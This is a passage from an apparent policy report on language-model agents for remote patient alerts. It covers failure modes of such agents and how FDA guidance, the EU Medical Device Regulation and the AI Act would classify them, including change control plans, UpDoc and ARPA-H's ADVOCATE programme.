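| The model describes the patient wrongly | The nurse may dismiss a true alert | The description conflicts with the readings or image | Show the readings and image beside the text |
| The nurse's phone makes no sound | She doesn't know about the alert | She doesn't acknowledge it | Contact a second person on another device |
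| The model rates an emergency as harmless | Nobody responds | A reviewer finds it later, or the patient goes to hospital | Let fixed rules send the most dangerous readings to a nurse whatever the model's rating |

Ordinary software can detect most of these failures within minutes or days, because something is late, missing or different from before. It can't detect the last one in the same way, because the model answers on time and in the right format, and every component works as designed. VitalAgent's safeguards had a similar limit, since Zhu and colleagues tested them only on tool failures that came with an error message.

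The fixed rule in the last row catches an oxygen saturation of 78%, but it misses a weight of 72.05 kg that is dangerous only for one patient. A clinic would need to run a silent trial like the one suggested for Sentinel to look for such misses before it lets the model hide any readings from the nurse.

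## United States and European Union rules for software that raises medical alerts

Medical device law and, in the European Union, the AI Act determine what a manufacturer must prove before selling alert software. The requirements in both the United States and the European Union depend heavily on the software's stated purpose, so two products built on the same language model can face different rules.

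### When American law treats software as a device

Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, prevent, cure or mitigate a disease or other condition. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that helps clinicians make decisions. To qualify under section 520(o)(1)(E), the software has to meet all four of these conditions:

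- Signals: it does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body.
- Information: it displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as test results or treatment guidelines.
- Professional user: it supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
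- Independent review: it lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA (2026) explains how it interprets these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance it revised on 6 January 2026 and reissued with a minor correction on 29 January. The guidance isn't legally binding, but its examples show which products the agency intends to regulate.

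Many monitoring systems fail the condition on signals because the FDA treats repeated measurements as a "pattern". Its examples include hourly oxygen readings and glucose readings every 30 minutes. A single blood pressure result is medical information, which exempt software may analyse. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two and does not specify how many readings per day make a pattern. Video can fail the same condition, because an image taken for another reason becomes a medical image when software analyses it for a medical purpose. However, the guidance has no example of a fall detector, and a maker might argue that detecting an accident is not diagnosing a disease.

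Software for urgent decisions does not meet the condition on independent review, even if it analyses only single readings. The FDA reasons that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to check a recommendation, and that automation bias increases under time pressure. Software that raises an alarm for stroke or sepsis is therefore a device, as is software that predicts hospital admission from a heart failure patient's daily heart rate, oxygen and blood pressure. Software that suggests an office visit or a lung test based on a COPD patient's average daily steps can be exempt, because the clinician has time to consider the suggestion.

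Under the revised guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that offers a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This policy does not cover urgent alerts. For example, it can cover a tool that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble, but not if the tool predicts that risk over the next 24 hours.

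The exemption also covers only software for licensed, registered or certified health professionals. Software that gives recommendations to patients or relatives is a device, although other FDA policies may leave low-risk products unregulated. Software could therefore be exempt when it sends a recommendation to a nurse but not when it sends the same recommendation to the patient's daughter. A monitoring technician with no licence or certificate would presumably also count as a lay user.

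A separate policy covers wellness products. National Law Review reports that the FDA won't focus its oversight on products that measure blood pressure, oxygen saturation or glucose if they meet certain criteria. A watch that only displays these readings might qualify, but one that warns of a medical emergency probably wouldn't.

### Updating a model after clearance

Most AI devices reach the American market through a 510(k) application, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A major change can require a new application, which is a problem if the product relies on a language model that its supplier updates every few months.

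A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer get approval for expected changes in advance. The plan describes each kind of change and the tests it must pass. Once the FDA has cleared the plan along with the product, the manufacturer can make changes consistent with the plan without filing a new application. The FDA explained this in its clearance letter for UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes.

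FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc shows what such a plan contains. The company may add newly approved insulins, offer the app in Spanish or Mandarin, and collect glucose readings from new sources. Every change must pass all its tests, and imported readings must exactly match those that patients enter by hand. The insulin calculation must also stay deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same dose. The listed changes do not include switching to a different language model.

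A plan for an agent like Sentinel could specify a test set of past readings, a minimum sensitivity for emergencies and a limit on how often repeated runs may disagree. A new model that passed could reach the clinic within days. But the test set would need many emergencies. With only 24, as in the Sentinel study, a fall in sensitivity from 96% to 86% would add two or three misses, which might be ordinary variation between runs.

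A plan also can't help if the supplier changes the model without telling the device maker. In 2024, the regulatory consultancy Innolitics suggested one possible check to the FDA, which was to rerun a performance test every night and look for a change in the results (*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, 2026).

Change control plans are still uncommon. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) counts 86 AI devices that the FDA authorised that quarter, and only 12 of the records mention such a plan.

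### Has the FDA authorised a language model for monitoring or triage?

UpDoc comes closest to the multimodal agents this report covers. The FDA cleared it in December 2025. Its maker, also called UpDoc, says it is the first cleared software device to use patient-facing large language models (UpDoc, 2026). Patients report their glucose, meals and symptoms by voice or text, and the app gives them insulin instructions under a plan their clinician has set.

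The app follows patients' readings, but the FDA cleared it for managing insulin, not for triage or emergency alerts. Its safety protocols cover only "non-emergency" high and low blood sugar. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) interprets the product as a conversational interface built around a fixed clinical protocol. This design resembles REMONI's, in which the language model talks to staff and fixed rules handle the alerts.

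In May 2026, Bayesian Health (2026) announced clearance for software that continuously checks hospital patients for sepsis. The software doesn't appear to be built on a language model. As of October 2026, no FDA-authorised monitoring or triage product seems to be built on one, but the public records aren't enough to be certain because they don't always describe the technology. The FDA's summary for UpDoc, for example, refers to a "Conversation Service" and never mentions a language model.

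Clearance is also weak evidence that a product helps patients. UpDoc's summary lists clinical studies as "not applicable". The FDA relied on usability tests, software documentation and the app's similarity to an older insulin system. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) reports that only 34 of 1,357 authorised AI devices were linked to registered prospective trials, and that only three had been evaluated using outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

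The FDA has not decided how it will evaluate generative AI products. In August 2026 it asked for comments on *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that proposes no change in policy. The paper ranks risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm an incorrect output could cause.

According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, the FDA is considering whether software for patients is riskier because patients are less able to judge its output. The agency recognises that escalating too often can be unsafe, as can escalating too rarely. It also suggests "shadow deployment", in which software runs in a live clinic without affecting care, like the silent trial suggested for Sentinel.

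According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), formal policy may be months or years away, and the FDA's discussion paper doesn't settle which generative AI functions are devices.

### ADVOCATE and its supervisory agent

ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, wants to get FDA authorisation for a far more independent agent. Its ADVOCATE programme is for people who have heart failure or have had a heart attack. ARPA-H says the agent would connect to patient records, help schedule appointments, write and modify prescriptions, and recommend when a clinician should step in.

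The programme also requires a "supervisory agent" to oversee clinical agents once they are in use. EverGlade's *ARPA-H Launches ADVOCATE to Transform Cardiovascular Care with Agentic AI*, a consultancy's account, lists the supervisory agent's tasks as real-time monitoring, auditability and control of the clinical AI. The agent must also work for other diseases, and it must not overburden clinicians. Other teams will install the technology in health systems and compare it with usual care. The programme lasts 39 months.

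A supervisory agent could probably catch a dangerous prescription because it has the prescription to check. A missed emergency would be harder to catch. If the clinical agent does not respond to a rapid weight gain, the supervisor will detect this only if it examines the readings itself, and if both agents use the same language model, they may miss the same things. The comparison with usual care is therefore the more important safeguard, provided it counts deaths and hospital admissions and not just how often the agents agree.

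### How two European laws apply to one product

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) covers software that its maker intends for medical purposes such as diagnosis, monitoring, prediction or treatment. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors vital signs is in class IIb if a change in them could put the patient in immediate danger. A notified body, which is an independent organisation designated by a national authority, must assess any product in class IIa or higher before it goes on sale.

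The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" AI systems. Under Article 6(1), these include AI systems that are medical devices, or safety components of medical devices, and must be assessed by a notified body. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), which explains the official guidance on applying the AI Act alongside the MDR, notes that the AI Act does not change a product's MDR class. A manufacturer can use one quality system and one set of technical documents for both laws if they cover everything each law requires.

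A system can also be high-risk under Article 6(2) if its purpose is listed in Annex III. The list includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems", in the same entry as software that classifies emergency calls or sets priorities for ambulances. The AI Act doesn't define the phrase. It could cover an agent that labels home readings as emergencies, but the rest of the entry concerns emergency services, so a court might limit the phrase to systems used in places such as emergency departments.

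The deadline for meeting the high-risk duties depends on how a system is classified. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed these duties. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in Annex III, which covers emergency triage under access to essential services. The date for AI in medical devices is 2 August 2028. An emergency triage system that is also a medical device seems to fall under both dates, so its maker would be safer preparing for the earlier one.

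The amending law clarifies the scope of the grace period for systems already on the market, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The grace period ends when a system's design changes significantly, so switching to a new language model might end it.

Once the duties apply, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. A nurse can't override a rating she never sees, so an agent that hides the readings it rates as harmless would at least have to keep them in a list she can open.

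The system must also record events automatically so that people can trace what it did. For a ranking agent, a useful log would include the model version, the records it fetched and the rating it gave. Clinics and other users must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months of logs would not be enough to reconstruct a fault like the one at Philips, which lasted two years.

After sale, the manufacturer must collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life. The MDR already requires manufacturers to monitor their medical devices, so these products must still be monitored during the postponement.

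### Four functions under both sets of rules

The table applies these rules to four functions from the earlier cases. The answers are interpretations, and a small change in a product's stated purpose could alter them.

| Function | United States | EU device law | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold alert | Device if it is urgent, uses frequent readings or goes to a relative; otherwise uncertain | Device if intended for medical monitoring | Does not apply to a fixed rule written by people |
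| Language model that judges heart rhythm alerts | Device | Device | High-risk, from 2 August 2028 |
| Written summary for a clinician | Uncertain | Uncertain | High-risk from 2 August 2028 if it is a device that needs a notified body |
| Agent that ranks home readings | Very probably a device | Device | High-risk, from 2 December 2027 if it counts as emergency triage, otherwise from 2 August 2028 |

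Under the FDA guidance, the maker of a system like VitalAgent would gain little by arguing that its language model receives only measurements and rhythm labels and never analyses the ECG itself. The guidance treats even five consecutive intervals between heartbeats as a pattern, and an urgency rating supports a time-critical decision.

Sentinel resembles the FDA's example of software that predicts heart failure admissions from daily readings. That software isn't exempt from regulation as a medical device because its output is specific and urgent, not because daily readings form a pattern. Sentinel's written reasons wouldn't exempt it either, since an emergency rating leaves the nurse little time to check them.

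Summaries are the hardest to classify. The FDA lists patient data summaries as a function that can be exempt. A weekly summary of daily blood pressure readings might qualify if it showed the nurse the underlying readings and any gaps. But if it also condensed a night of continuous heart rate data, it would be analysing a pattern. In Europe, software that only stores or transmits records is generally not a medical device, but a language model that selects which readings to mention does more than that.

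A summary may therefore reach clinicians with no outside check, although the best model in Shukla and colleagues' benchmark left out more than half of the abnormal events.

### The case for lighter rules and for stricter ones

Marty Makary, who was FDA commissioner when the guidance came out in January, said it would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) quotes him but finds no fundamental shift towards deregulation, because most earlier policies remain.

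Supporters of faster approval often point to patients who can't get care. Nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist, according to ARPA-H. UpDoc's chief executive, Sharif Vakili, argues that agents could improve access and relieve clinician burnout, but he also wants clinical AI "held to the highest standard".

Innolitics, a consultancy, wants the FDA to accept less evidence before sale in return for more afterwards, because models are updated so quickly. A study before sale measures one version of a model months before launch, and its cost can bankrupt a small company. Monitoring after sale covers the version that patients use and can find problems that nobody predicted. Innolitics's clients would save money this way, but its point about outdated versions is sound, as the falling sensitivity of successive Gemini models showed. Pennic (2026) reports in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on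 Generative AI Medical Devices* that ATA Action, a telemedicine lobby group, has also asked the FDA for change control plans, along with regulatory sandboxes and manufacturer accountability.

The FDA makes the main argument for strict rules on urgent alerts, which is that a clinician under time pressure can't independently review a recommendation. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Cooley, calls this position controversial. Doctors routinely make urgent decisions, and the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 article published by an aeronautics institute.

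Newer evidence supports the concern that software can mislead doctors, but not the FDA's distinction between urgent and non-urgent software. In the Pakistani trial with ChatGPT, physicians had about 12 minutes per case, and those who received some wrong recommendations still did worse. If wrong recommendations can mislead doctors who have time to think, exempting non-urgent software because a doctor will review it is also risky.

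The FDA may not accept Innolitics' proposal to exchange some evidence before sale for monitoring after sale. Lenz (2026) writes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the agency has allowed for this kind of trade in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to make it in practice. For alert software, monitoring after sale would also have to find missed emergencies, which may not appear in the maker's own data. If regulators accept less evidence before sale, they could require the maker to check the software's ratings against later hospital admissions and deaths, and to report the emergencies that the software rated as harmless.
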